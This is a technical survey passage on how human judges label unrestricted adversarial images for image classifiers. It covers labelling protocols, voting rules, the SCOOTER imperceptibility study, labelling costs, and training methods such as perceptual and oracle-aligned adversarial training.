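The contest's GitHub repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results. Scores are measured on the 80% of pictures for which a model does not abstain. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all the warm-up attacks. The best earlier entry, from January 2019, had scored 95% on the ℓ2 attack. Brown and colleagues had warned that a good warm-up score might mean little. They stopped both norm-bounded attacks with a trivial defence that added random noise to the input and rounded the output to 0 or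 1.

According to a status note from April 2020, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. That phase is still listed in the repository as a future event. The last change to the code dates from 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. The repository contains no explanation for the halt. No determined attacker therefore ever tested the rules for human judging, and nobody knows how often judges would have disagreed or defenders would have appealed.

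### The choices every labelling study makes

Smaller studies have had to make many of the same decisions, starting with what to ask. Raters in a robustness study have to say which class a picture shows, and even that requires instructions, because two people can recognize the same object and still label it differently. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) collected labels for 2,629 perturbed CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a leading robust model. Its instructions defined "automobile" to include SUVs and "truck" to mean only big trucks, with pickup trucks in neither class.

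The next decision is whether judges may decline to answer. Reznik and colleagues used a forced choice between two classes, and participants also marked their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image had been generated so that two robust classifiers confidently disagreed about it, and the researchers wanted to know which classifier people would agree with. A forced choice suits a comparison of two models, but an image that resembles neither class still receives a vote for one of them.

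*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* uses a "cannot tell" button instead, because its perturbations can be large enough to turn the object into coloured noise. With such an image, people forced to choose among ten classes would pick the original one about 10% of the time by chance. "Cannot tell" is also the closest practical equivalent of ⊥, the oracle's answer for an image that shows no class. However, a tired participant can press the button to avoid looking closely.

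The number and kind of judges vary widely across studies. Reznik and colleagues recruited participants online and collected ten judgements for each of 1,008 images. Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people label 100 digits each. The raters in the CIFAR-10 study were three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. Team members know the dataset and are likely to take care, but they also know the study's purpose.

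Online participants are harder to supervise, so researchers build in checks. Reznik and colleagues mixed five unmistakable photographs into each session of 203 trials and repeated 30 earlier images at the end to see whether people gave the same answers. They also counted answers given in under a second and runs of more than five identical responses. Together, these checks removed 4 of 64 participants. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* uses unperturbed images as attention checks and sets a separate pass mark for each dataset, because even careful people misidentify some of the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. Its published protocol is ready for a large study, but so far it has only been piloted with five people.

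The other images a judge sees can also affect the answer. Tramèr and colleagues left half of each person's digits unmodified. The CIFAR-10 raters labelled the perturbed images before seeing the clean versions, so they could not use the clean ones to work out the answer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, no participant saw the same picture at two perturbation levels. The study also included pictures with random noise of the same ℓ2 size as the attack, to separate the attack's effect from that of any equally large disturbance.

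### From votes to a label

A study with several judges needs a rule for combining their answers. The three rules below have different purposes and can give different results for the same image.

| Rule | Used by | Judges | Effect of meeting the rule | Effect of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Brown and colleagues | At least 3 per image | The image gets the agreed class and can break a model | The attack does not count |
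| 70% agreement | Tramèr and colleagues | 40 in all | The image gets the agreed class | "No consensus" |
| Two of four raters, or one confident human, choose the original class | *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* | 3 people and GPT-4 | The image stays in the benchmark with its original label | The image is invalid and leaves the benchmark |

Suppose an attacker has perturbed a picture of a cat. Two people and GPT-4 label it a dog, while a third person is highly confident that it is a cat. The unanimity rule leaves the picture without a usable label. The 70% rule changes its label to dog, because three of the four raters agree. The last rule still counts it as a valid picture of a cat.

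The last rule is lenient because it tests whether the original object is still recognisable to someone, whatever the majority answers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* considered counting an image as valid if at least one person labelled it correctly, but found that people who lacked confidence were often correct anyway. If four raters guessed at random among ten classes, at least one would choose the original label about 34% of the time, and at least two would do so about 5% of the time. The adopted rule classified 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid. A majority rule would probably have rejected more.

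A threshold also leaves some images without an agreed label. When Tramèr and colleagues changed a limited number of pixels in 100 digits, people reached no consensus on 18 of them. A lack of consensus differs from ⊥, because judges who split between 3 and 5 each see a digit.

The published counts for that experiment show how easily voting rules get mixed up. Tramèr and colleagues report that at least 70% of judges agreed on a new digit for 55 images and on the original digit for 34. With the 18 undecided images, the total is 107, but there were only 100 images. The earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which reports the same study, gives 48 instead of 55 in its text, which brings the total to 100, but its table still says 55%. The higher figure may count every image whose most common answer changed, since both papers use that looser rule when they test models on the successful attacks.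 If so, the choice of rule alone raised the attack's success rate by seven percentage points.

### SCOOTER and the question of whether an image looks altered

Some attacks have no norm bound but are still supposed to go unnoticed, for example by recolouring a background wall. Their inventors often claim that people cannot see the change. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a standard procedure for testing this claim and applies it to six attacks.

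They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each with a single labelled object and no obvious editing. They used six attacks to try to fool a ResNet-50 network adversarially trained at 4/255. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, image generators that can redraw a picture with small differences.

Participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and first had to pass two tests. They read digits in five colour-blindness plates, where one mistake disqualified them, and then picked out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 106 images one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real photographs and fifty came from the attack under test. The other six were attention checks, of which three were badly distorted pictures and three contained a written instruction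 to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two of the six was excluded.

These filters removed many people. Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 participants to the first experiment and kept 74. The colour-blindness test excluded 17, the comprehension test 16 and the attention checks 5, while another 16 dropped out for other reasons. Everyone had declared normal colour vision beforehand, and some of those who failed the colour-blindness test were probably inattentive. Across all six experiments, 346 people supplied 34,600 ratings.

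Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to decide whether an attack was imperceptible. The test assumes that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, and the data must rule out a difference that large in either direction. They based the margin on how much the average rating of real photographs varied in simulated samples from the first three experiments. Finding no significant difference between the ratings would not have been enough, because a small or noisy study would often find none.

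All six attacks failed the test. In the table, the success rate is the share of photographs an attack turned into images that fooled the network.

| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Altered images GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89% |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90% |
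| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29% |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61% |

Even AdvPP, the hardest to spot, left a gap of 1.1 points, more than five times the margin. It also fooled the network least often, while Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and was the most conspicuous. The same attacks may not be as visible in other settings. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust network may force attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary one would. Their participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented.

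The real photographs got lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments than in the others, although they came from the same collection. Participants in those two experiments also took longer, about 23 minutes compared with 18 or 19. When the altered images are harder to detect, people evidently become suspicious of the real ones too. Ratings from separate experiments are therefore hard to compare, and the gap between real and altered images within each experiment is more informative than the score of the altered images alone.

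Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate every image, using instructions based on those for the participants, at a small fraction of the price. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and caught most images from four of the attacks. But it missed most AdvPP images, giving them an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. GPT-4o can therefore serve as a preliminary screen for crude attacks, but a high rating from it is weak evidence that people wouldn't notice the change. Automatic measures of image quality did even worse. A score combining eight of them ranked Natural Color Fool first.

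### Why "looks altered" and "changed class" are different findings

Fazlija and colleagues define a successful unrestricted attack as one that keeps the class label people most often give the image and produces an image that looks about as genuine to people as real ones do. Their participants judged only how genuine the images looked. All six attacks failed on this measure, but the ratings do not show how many of the images had lost their original class.

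A photograph of a green lizard with unnatural red patches looks altered but still shows a lizard, so a classifier that calls it something else is wrong. An image can also show a different class without looking altered. For 39% of the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images, the robust model and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class, and many of these images clearly show an object of that class. Nobody asked the raters whether the images looked altered, but a clear picture of the wrong animal may not look suspicious.

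The judgement that matters to an attacker depends on the attack. People who stream a boxing match illegally need to preserve the content but don't care whether the video looks tampered with. Gilmer and colleagues contrast them with an attacker who hides a voice assistant command in a television advertisement, and who needs the sound to seem innocent to anyone in the room. The advertisement's subject hardly matters to that attacker.

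Asking people to compare an image with its original is a stricter test, and corresponds to Gilmer and colleagues' indistinguishable perturbation. SCOOTER's participants saw each image on its own and might never see the original, so they could miss a change of wall colour that would be obvious side by side.

The oracle label depends only on the class people assign to an image, which SCOOTER's test does not collect. An attack can fail the test and still produce genuine model errors, and an attack that passed could have replaced the object with a convincing picture of something else. The missing class judgement matters most for ACA, which often produces an entirely new image that only vaguely resembles the original photograph.

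## What human labels cost, and why training cannot wait for them

A research group can afford to have people label the perturbed images from a test set. Labelling those from a training run costs hundreds of times more, and even if a group could pay for it, the labels would arrive too late to use.

### The price of one judgement

Reznik and colleagues paid their online participants $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $4 a session. Each participant made 168 judgements, not counting attention checks and repeats, so sixty participants made 10,080 judgements for about $240 in wages. That is 2.4 cents per judgement, or 24 cents for an image judged by ten people. At this rate, one person makes about 500 judgements an hour.

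The actual cost is higher, because Reznik and colleagues presumably also had to pay the four participants they excluded, and they recruited through Prolific, which charges a fee on top of wages. The fee is a third of wages for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies, according to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*. With the four extra sessions and the academic fee, each judgement costs 3.4 cents. Lower wages would not reduce this much, because Prolific requires at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12.

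Stricter screening raises the price further. Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 participants across six experiments and kept 346. They put the cost of one experiment, with 50 usable participants rating 100 images each, at about £215 ($293), or 5.9 cents per rating, including payments to people they filtered out. The price is higher partly because their participants produced only about 330 usable ratings an hour.

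### From a test set to a training run

The table applies the lowest of these prices, 2.4 cents, to four jobs on CIFAR-10, with ten judgements for every perturbed image.

| Job | Perturbed images | Wages | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one model on 10,000 attacked images | 10,000 | $2,400 | 200 |
| Do the same for the 98 models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 | 980,000 | $233,000 | 19,400 |
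| Train one small model for 110 epochs | 5.5 million | $1.3 million | 109,000 |
| Train a record model of 2024 | 500 million | $119 million | 9.9 million |

The third row assumes 50,000 training images, each perturbed once per epoch (one pass through the training set). Addepalli and colleagues report that training for 110 epochs took 7 hours and 16 minutes on a single graphics processor. About 15,000 people would have to label images without a break for those seven hours to keep pace with the processor. The fourth row uses the best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic.

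These figures are rough, and most of the simplifications make them too low. Reznik and colleagues asked people to choose between two classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, and judges would also need a "cannot be labelled" option, so each answer would probably take longer. At Fazlija and colleagues' price, the 110-epoch run would cost $3.2 million. The calculation also assumes that only finished images need labels. A PGD attack typically moves each training image in about ten steps, always away from the original label. An attack that searched for real disagreement with people would need a new human label after each step, which would multiply the cost by about ten.

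Collecting one judgement per image instead of ten would cut the run to $131,000 and 10,900 hours. But the training data would then contain every mistake and careless click, and nobody could tell a careless answer from an ambiguous image.

### Ways to buy fewer labels

Human labels are more affordable for testing than for training, so the existing ways of saving labels mostly concern tests. One simple way is to show people only the images that a model gets wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* did this for 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images, which saved 74% of the work. It assumed that people would still see the original class in the other 7,371. Some of those images may have changed class while the model kept its old answer, and the procedure counts these invariance-based errors as successes. The paper therefore presents its estimate of human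 accuracy on the full set as an upper bound.

Tramèr and colleagues made one set of attacks for all models, mainly, they say, because human labels are expensive. For each handwritten digit, their program tries small rotations and shifts to find the nearest training image of a different class, then alters the digit to be more like that image. The process doesn't use a classifier, so the same human labels can be used to score any number of classifiers. The 4,000 human judgements Tramèr and colleagues collected would cost about $95 at Reznik and colleagues' rate.

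A shared set is not tailored to the model being tested, so a model may do well on it and still fail badly on images designed against that model. In tests by Reznik and colleagues, four classifiers agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of judgements when the images targeted other models, but on only about half when the images targeted the classifier itself. A shared set also does not adapt to later defences, whose designers can study the images beforehand.

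Later researchers can reuse published labels for free. Tramèr and colleagues released their images and the human answers, and Fazlija and colleagues released their ratings. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional classifiers on their 1,008 images without collecting more human answers. But labels can only be reused for the question people were originally asked. Fazlija and colleagues' ratings measure how genuine an image looks, so they cannot serve as oracle labels.

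Choosing images on which two classifiers disagree, as Reznik and colleagues did, also saves labels, because a human label cannot show which classifier is closer to people if both give the same answer. They kept the three strongest disagreements for each combination of classifiers and classes. Their images were newly generated, not photographs perturbed within a bound, though the same selection would work for perturbed photographs. Such a collection is deliberately unrepresentative, so it can be used to rank classifiers but not to measure how often they fail on ordinary attacked images. It also leaves out the mistakes that both classifiers share.

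Fazlija and colleagues reduced the number of participants instead. After three experiments with 61 to 74 people each, they drew 50 million simulated subsets per attack from the results and found that 50 people gave stable averages, so they used 50 in the remaining three experiments. This works for estimating an attack's average rating, but it leaves little evidence about any one image. In the DiffAttack experiment, 2,500 ratings covered about 1,340 altered images, an average of fewer than two per image. A study that needs a label for every image cannot reduce its number of participants this way.

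A flexible labelling scheme could save votes by stopping early when judges agree. Reznik and colleagues collected a fixed number of judgements per image, so a picture that everyone recognised took as many as one that split the judges. The bird-or-bicycle contest came closer to a flexible scheme, since its review board could call in more judges for a disputed picture.

That contest also limited submissions. Brown and colleagues allowed each team ten attacks a day and restricted entry to people who had published a paper or had written to the review board. With three judges answering two questions about each picture, ten attacks would cost less than $2 to judge at Reznik and colleagues' rate. The daily limit therefore mattered mainly because an automated attacker could otherwise submit thousands of pictures. It weakened attackers only a little, because they could still run as many trials as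 they liked on their own machines and were restricted only in how often they could find out what the judges would accept.

A language model can screen images before people see them. Fazlija and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would rate 2,966 images for $4.90 at June 2025 prices. They compare this with $293 for a human study of 5,000 ratings. GPT-4o is therefore about 35 times cheaper per rating, though the totals differ by a factor of 60 because the human study includes more ratings. People would still have to check the subtle attacks that GPT-4o tends to miss.

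### Why the labels arrive too late

Addepalli and colleagues write that labelling adversarial images is "expensive and cannot be done while training networks", so even free labels would not be available during training.

Adversarial training computes each batch of perturbations from the model's current weights, which the previous batch has just changed. People therefore cannot label the images in advance, and training would have to wait for their labels on each batch before making the next. Hiring more people would shorten each wait, but they would still have to label the batches one after another.

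With 1,000 images per batch, a run of 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 has 5,500 updates. If 10,000 people were always ready to label and each answered within six seconds, roughly the pace of Reznik and colleagues' participants, waiting for them would add about nine hours to a seven-hour run. The wait would grow to almost four days if the labels for each batch took a minute to arrive, and to about 15 years if they took a day.

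A human label on a perturbed image stays correct, but the image loses its value for training as the model changes, because it may no longer fool the model. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, note that the perturbed images change with every update, so the attack has to be repeated throughout training.

This happens more slowly than one might expect. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, saved a model at the end of three successive epochs, attacked each saved version, and tested the resulting images on the model from the following epoch. They compared the number of errors and the loss that the images caused in the old and new versions. Both ratios were above 0.93 for all three saved versions, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Images made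 for separately trained copies of the model transferred less well.

A laboratory could try to exploit this by perturbing the whole training set at once, having it labelled, and training on the result for four epochs. It would need 28 rounds of labelling instead of 5,500, and wages would fall to about $330,000. If each round took a week, training would take just over half a year.

The plan has three problems. Zheng and colleagues found that weights change drastically early in training, so perturbations from the first epochs tend to be useless later. Training programs also usually crop or shift each picture at random in every epoch, and a perturbation computed for one crop does not fit the next. The most serious problem is that adversarial training is supposed to use the worst image within the bound, and an image that still fools the model is not necessarily the worst. Zheng and colleagues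 deal with this by starting from the previous epoch's perturbation and adding at least one new attack step, which cut training on CIFAR-10 from 33 hours to about two with similar robustness. Each new step produces a new picture that no human has labelled, but they did not need new labels because they kept the original ones throughout.

### Training on labels bought in advance

Human labels can be ready in time for training if the images do not depend on the model. Rauter and colleagues used the program by Tramèr and colleagues to make 500 altered MNIST digits, had ten people label each one, and used the most common answer as its label. At Reznik and colleagues' rate, these 5,000 judgements would cost about $120.

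They then trained networks on these images, once with the human labels and once with labels that the program had assigned. In the table, PGD accuracy is how often a network's prediction matches the original label under an attack at ε = 0.3. The last column shows how often it matches the human label on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand.

| Training | Unperturbed digits | PGD accuracy | Agreement with people on altered digits |
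|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then 500 images with automatic labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then 500 images with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and 500 images with human labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining the adversarially trained network with human labels raised its agreement with people by about nine points, while retraining it with automatic labels halved that agreement. Retraining the ordinary network with the automatic labels reduced its accuracy on unperturbed digits to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. Many of those labels must have been wrong, and Rauter and colleagues conclude that the program does not determine labels correctly.

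However, human labels did not solve the problem. Using them after adversarial training reduced the network's PGD accuracy by more than a third. Mixing both kinds of image in every step worked better, but the network still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from a single small network on MNIST and each robustness column is based on 100 test images.

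Even in the mixed version, people had labelled only the 500 fixed images. The program made 1,000 new PGD images at every step, and these all kept their original labels.

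## The case for estimating the human label during training

Addepalli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog. An attacker who may change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, twice the usual bound, can make the frog look partly like a deer. Adversarial training still labels this picture "frog", which trains the network to ignore deer-like features it needs to recognise deer in other pictures.

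They blame this conflict for the accuracy networks lose when the training bound doubles. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 trained with four methods. The last two columns show accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA, a strong gradient-based attack.

| Method | Unperturbed, trained at 8/255 | Unperturbed, trained at 16/255 | GAMA at 16/255, trained at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255, trained at 16/255 |
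|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 81.12% | 64.93% | 15.77% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 80.53% | 75.30% | 19.27% | 10.10% |
| AWP | 80.47% | 71.63% | 19.66% | 15.92% |
| FAT | 84.36% | 75.27% | 15.18% | 22.93% |

PGD-AT is the standard method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES penalises differences between the network's predictions on the perturbed and unperturbed versions of a picture. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) builds on TRADES and also perturbs the network's own weights. FAT (friendly adversarial training) stops each attack early. Training at 16/255 with TRADES or AWP even made the network less robust to perturbations of that size.

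Wrong labels are probably only part of the cause. Addepalli and colleagues also tested a schedule that trains at 8/255 and then at 16/255 for only five epochs. With PGD-AT, this schedule gave 72.04% accuracy on unperturbed pictures, seven points more than training at 16/255 throughout, although the labels were the same. The network saw fewer wrongly labelled pictures, which may explain part of the gain, but large perturbations also make training harder.

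A small bound avoids the conflict but leaves the network unprotected against larger changes that people would ignore. People also cannot label the pictures fast enough to keep up with training. The remaining option is to estimate their labels from something a program can calculate.

### LPIPS, a computed measure of similarity

Several of these methods use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure of the distance between two pictures. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. Pixel distances such as the ℓ2 norm match human perception poorly. For example, blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot but moves it only a small ℓ2 distance from the original. LPIPS instead compares the features that a neural network detects in the two pictures.

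An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid, and each position in the grid holds a list of numbers, called activations, that record features such as edges or textures. To calculate LPIPS, a program feeds both pictures through the same network and scales every list of activations to length 1. It then compares the lists at matching positions:

d(x, x₀) = sum over layers l of [ average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (a_l − a₀_l)‖² ].

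Here a_l and a₀_l are the scaled activations of the two pictures in layer l, w_l contains a weight for each feature, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The weights can all be 1, or they can be fitted to human judgements.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 such judgements. In the main task, people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. A distance measure was scored by the share of people who agreed with its choice, so guessing would score 50%. Averaged over six test sets, a typical person would score 73.9%. Distances based on three ordinary classification networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, and the ℓ2 distance scored 63.2%. The best network's score was about halfway between those of ℓ2 and a typical person.

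None of these people were asked to say what a patch showed. Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep the meaning of a picture from influencing the answers. They point out that similarity has several senses, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. LPIPS therefore approximates how alike two pictures look, and two pictures can look very alike even when one shows a 3 and the other a 5.

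### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to redraw the region that an attacker may search. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over d(x, x*) ≤ ε of L(θ, x*, y) ],

where d is the square root of an LPIPS distance with no fitted weights. The label y is still the original one. If people cannot tell x* from x, they will give both the same label, so the original label is safe as long as LPIPS correctly identifies which changes are imperceptible.

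Laidlaw and colleagues showed online participants an original picture and an attacked version in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second gap between them, and asked whether the two were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers across seven kinds of attack at three strengths. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an older classification network, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of participants who answered "different".

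PAT's main benefit is protection against attacks that were not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes to the JPEG compression. They counted a picture as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy by this measure was 0.5% for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 12.3% for one trained against ℓ2 attacks and 32.5% for the better version of PAT. LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that people find similarly noticeable, so one LPIPS bound can cover all five. An ℓ∞ bound would have to be huge to include even a small spatial distortion.

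This breadth came with lower accuracy elsewhere. The same PAT network classified 72.6% of unperturbed pictures correctly, compared with 81.7% for ℓ∞ training, and 45.0% correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 55.7%. A stronger attack that searched within an LPIPS bound reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. The version with the best combined result also calculated LPIPS with the network being trained, so the network partly determined the limit on the attacks it was trained against.

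PAT aims only at changes that people do not notice. But anyone can see that the picture of the partly deer-like frog has changed, and it is unclear what its label should now be.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues set out to handle such pictures with Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT). Their ideal network would follow the oracle label even when an attack changes it. Because they have no human labels, they settle for goals they can measure without them:

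- a good balance between accuracy on unperturbed pictures and robustness to valid attacks;
- robustness to every attack within 8/255, which they regard as imperceptible on CIFAR-10;
- robustness within 16/255 to attacks that they expect to preserve the human label.

The reduced list omits the goal that the network should switch to the new label when people do. OA-AT partly allows for such switches in training, but none of the tests measures whether the network makes them correctly.

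On CIFAR-10, the bound on the attacks is 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises steadily to 16/255. Until the bound reaches 12/255, training works much as in TRADES. The network learns the true labels of unperturbed pictures and to give similar predictions on the perturbed versions. In the last quarter, as the bound rises from 12/255 to 16/255, training alternates between two kinds of step, each with its own attack.

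One kind of step uses an attack meant to preserve the human label. It looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

L_CE(x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ).

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which grows as the network gives the true label less probability. The attack has to fool the network while keeping the picture similar to the original. The network learns to make the same prediction for the resulting picture as for the original. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the last quarter of training.

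The other kind of step uses an attack meant to change what people see. It maximises cross-entropy alone, within a wider bound of 24/255, and produces a perturbation δ_ref. The program then clips δ_ref to the current bound to get a smaller perturbation δ. For the picture x + δ, the network's target is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ_ref),

where f gives a probability for each class. The network's own prediction on the heavily altered picture thus serves as an estimate of what people would see in it. The mixing weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 over the last quarter, so the estimate gradually gains influence.

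Suppose the network gives the original picture probabilities of 0.9 for frog and 0.1 for deer, and gives the heavily altered version 0.3 and 0.7. With α = 0.8, the target for frog is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the target for deer is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. TRADES would use targets of 0.9 and 0.1, so the mixed target allows the network to give frog a lower probability.

The target still favours frog, as it nearly always will. With two classes and α = 0.8, the target can favour deer only if the network gave the original picture less than a 62.5% chance of being a frog, even when the network is certain that the altered picture shows a deer. OA-AT therefore allows the network some doubt about oracle-sensitive images but hardly ever trains it to predict their new label.

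### Results and ablations

The main comparison is with AWP, then the leading method on RobustBench among those that used no extra training data. With a WideResNet-34-10, a larger network than the ResNet-18, the two methods are about equally accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures (85.32% for OA-AT and 85.36% for AWP). Under AutoAttack at 8/255, OA-AT reaches 58.04% and AWP 56.17%. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues used Square and Ray-S, two attacks that use trial and error on the model's outputs instead of gradients. OA-AT scores 35.31% against these attacks and AWP 30.87%. OA-AT also did better on CIFAR-100, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on ten ImageNet classes, and it took no longer to train. These results are from 2022, and the RobustBench record is now much higher.

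Addepalli and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 with parts of the method removed to see which ones matter. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Unperturbed | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, trained at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| Without the LPIPS term | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
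| Without the mixed target | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Without either, bound fixed at 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

The full method is 8.6 points more accurate on unperturbed pictures than the version in the last row. The rising bound alone accounts for 5.5 of those points, and the two parts that estimate human perception add the other 3.1, as well as 0.9 points at 8/255. Most of the recovered accuracy thus comes from the training schedule, though the rising bound also reduces the number of badly labelled pictures that the network sees.

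At 16/255, the two parts lower the score. Under GAMA this could be a good sign, because a network that correctly switches from frog to deer is marked wrong when the test still counts "frog" as right. The drop under Square is harder to explain this way, since Addepalli and colleagues expect Square to preserve the human label. That drop is only 0.85 points, but it is large compared with the standard deviation on this test, which was about 0.14 points over three training runs. OA-AT's advantage over AWP at 16/255 must therefore come from other changes, such as the rising bound. In the larger network, removing the LPIPS term lowered the score on unperturbed pictures by 1.85 points and made almost no difference at 16/255.

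Estimating the label thus mainly helped accuracy on ordinary pictures, which is useful because training with AWP at 16/255 lowered that accuracy by almost nine points. However, a softer target could have this effect even if it matched human judgement poorly, because it makes training less strict.

### Image contrast

Balaji and colleagues observed that some pictures change class at a smaller perturbation than others. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that contrast is an important reason. If a grey bird differs from a grey sky by only 20 steps, a perturbation of 16 steps can erase most of its outline. The same perturbation would barely change a black bird on a white background.

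They measure contrast by calculating how far each pixel lies from the average in each colour channel, keeping the 20% of pixels that deviate most, and taking the variance of the intensities among those pixels. In their examples, attacks at the larger bounds change what low-contrast pictures seem to show, while high-contrast pictures keep their class. They also sorted the test pictures into ten groups by contrast and found that OA-AT's advantage over AWP grew with contrast.

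They take this as evidence that OA-AT makes a network more robust where the human label stays the same, and not where it changes. The pattern fits that explanation, but high-contrast pictures may also be easier to defend for other reasons, and no one outside the research team judged at what point each picture changed class. Still, contrast has an advantage over the signals that earlier methods used to set a separate radius for each picture, because it depends only on the picture and so cannot be distorted by a model's mistakes.

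Some researchers already choose a smaller bound for a whole dataset on similar grounds. Addepalli and colleagues set the limit of imperceptible change for SVHN at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 value, because many SVHN images have low contrast. In 2026, *SORA* reduced its bound to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a greyscale medical dataset, to avoid accidentally changing the true labels. Both groups chose the number by their own judgement.

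### The model and the attack in place of the human

OA-AT uses two substitutes for human judgments. It uses the type of attack to decide whether an image counts as oracle-invariant or oracle-sensitive, and the network's own prediction to label the oracle-sensitive images. Neither the paper by Addepalli and colleagues nor its supplement reports a study in which people labelled the images.

The network's prediction can be wrong in two ways. If the altered picture still looks like a frog but the network classifies it as a deer, the mixed target rewards a sensitivity-based error. If the picture now looks like a deer but the network still predicts "frog", both halves of the target are "frog", and training reinforces an invariance-based error. The high value of α limits the harm from the first error but not from the second.

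The argument for using the attack type starts from the observation that an attack usually fools an ordinary network by adding something that looks like noise, but often has to add recognisable parts of another class to fool an adversarially trained one. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives independent examples. Boats that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 mistakes for cars have acquired parts that look like wheels, and one ship could pass for a car at first glance after a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.12. But a horse in the same figure is still clearly a horse after a perturbation of size 1.2, so an attack on a robust network does not always change what people see.

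Addepalli and colleagues also support the assumption with a simplified model. One feature, representing what people look at, equals the true label (+1 or −1) about 90% of the time. Many other features are only weakly related to the label. Suppose there are 900 of these, each with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each one by 0.2 away from the label makes it wrong almost every time without touching the feature that people use. A more robust classifier would use only the strong feature, so an attacker would have to change that one. However, a shift of 0.2 only moves it from 1 to 0.8, which wouldn't change a person's answer. So even in this model, an attack on the robust classifier moves the input toward an oracle-sensitive example but doesn't produce one unless the bound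 is much larger.

The supplement also contains a theorem that some value of λ makes the result of the LPIPS attack oracle-invariant. The proof lets λ grow without limit, which penalizes changes in the network's features so heavily that the perturbation changes almost nothing, which preserves the label. The theorem therefore does not support λ = 1, the value that Addepalli and colleagues chose by looking at examples and tuning the results.

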